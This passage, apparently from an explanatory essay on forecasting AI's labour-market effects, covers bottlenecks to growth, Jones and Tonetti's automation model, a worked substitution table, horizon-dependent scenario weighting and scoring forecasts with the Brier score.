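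A forecaster could identify the right tasks and still miss the largest effects, which may come from combinations that nobody foresees. When smartphones arrived, observers could have predicted their use for navigation, payments and dealing with customers. Few would have guessed that ride-hailing, which combines all three, would become what Kerr considers smartphones' largest effect on the workforce so far. Kerr would have bet on oDesk, later Upwork, a company founded in 2003 that let employers hire people anywhere in the world for digital work. In November 2025, Uber was worth $208 billion and Upwork $2.1 billion, though market value doesn't measure effects on jobs.

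### Bottlenecks and continuing demand for people

Economists who expect gradual change emphasize bottlenecks, the weak links that limit output however well everything else works. The classic example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed. According to Conversable Economist (2026), Charles Jones notes that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. American economic growth still stayed near 2% a year.

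Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that within tasks, the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people. Over 30 years, a 3-point gap makes machines about 2.4 times as productive relative to people as they were at the start. Moving a task to a machine therefore brings continuing gains. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, attributes about half of past growth to automation. Even so, their model predicts slow change. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that the model puts output 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

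A simple calculation shows why bottlenecks matter so much. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, the value Schmidt and colleagues use. If AI makes unlimited amounts of some tasks available and everyone else keeps doing the same work as before,

new output ÷ old output = 1 ÷ (1 − s),

where s is the share of costs that those tasks made up at the start.

| Share of work that AI makes unlimited | Output compared with before |
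|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The same formula supports both sides of the debate. Even if machines do unlimited amounts of a tenth of all work, output rises by only 11%, which fits the history of computers. But raising the automated share from 98% to 99% doubles output, as much as automating the first half of all work. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) therefore argues that growth will accelerate only when AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. The disagreement is largely about how soon that will happen, and past data can't settle it because they all come from economies where people still did many of the tasks.

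Researchers disagree about which tasks will remain bottlenecks. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that people will still be needed for work that is new, so AI's gains will resemble those from electricity or computing. That assumption is less secure now that AI is doing more original research. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that physical tasks could keep people in work if automating them remains too expensive. The high cost of robots supports this argument for the next few years, but the argument may not hold over several decades.

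Demand can also keep people employed after a machine can do their main task. Kerr expects that most parents would still want an adult on a self-driving school bus, if only to look after the children. That person might start lessons on the way, which would make the job more like teaching. Restrepo's model, as Fortune (2026) reports, also allows for much of today's work never being automated, because computing power would be more valuable in other uses. In that model, however, the value of computing power still determines the wage, so keeping a job does not protect its pay.

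Slow growth in total output would not protect every occupation. A company can replace its translators this year even if negotiations and deliveries still limit how much it sells. Bottlenecks like these are therefore a better reason to doubt a sudden change in the whole economy than to doubt large losses in particular jobs.

### Letting the weight depend on the horizon

A forecaster can leave this debate unsettled but still has to estimate how likely AI is to leave the range of past experience soon. Suppose the effect is −0.39, the pooled estimate, if AI stays within that range, and −3.0 if AI comes to do most cognitive tasks. With a 2% chance of the second case within three years, the average forecast is −0.44. With a 20% chance within ten years, it is −0.91, and most of the predicted loss comes from a case about which older estimates provide little evidence.

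This is one reason to be more cautious about long forecasts. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) notes that Acemoglu deliberately looked no further than ten years ahead. The forecaster should also report the two cases separately, because −0.91 describes neither. Lee similarly argues that even a 10% chance that an occupation shrinks can matter more to policymakers than a small average change.

Lee recommends scoring forecasts repeatedly as results come in, for example with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave a 20% chance scores 0.04 if the event does not happen and 0.64 if it does. A single score is weak evidence, but scores for many occupations over several years would show whether forecasts that rely on evidence from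 robots and software do better than those that rely mainly on recent data.
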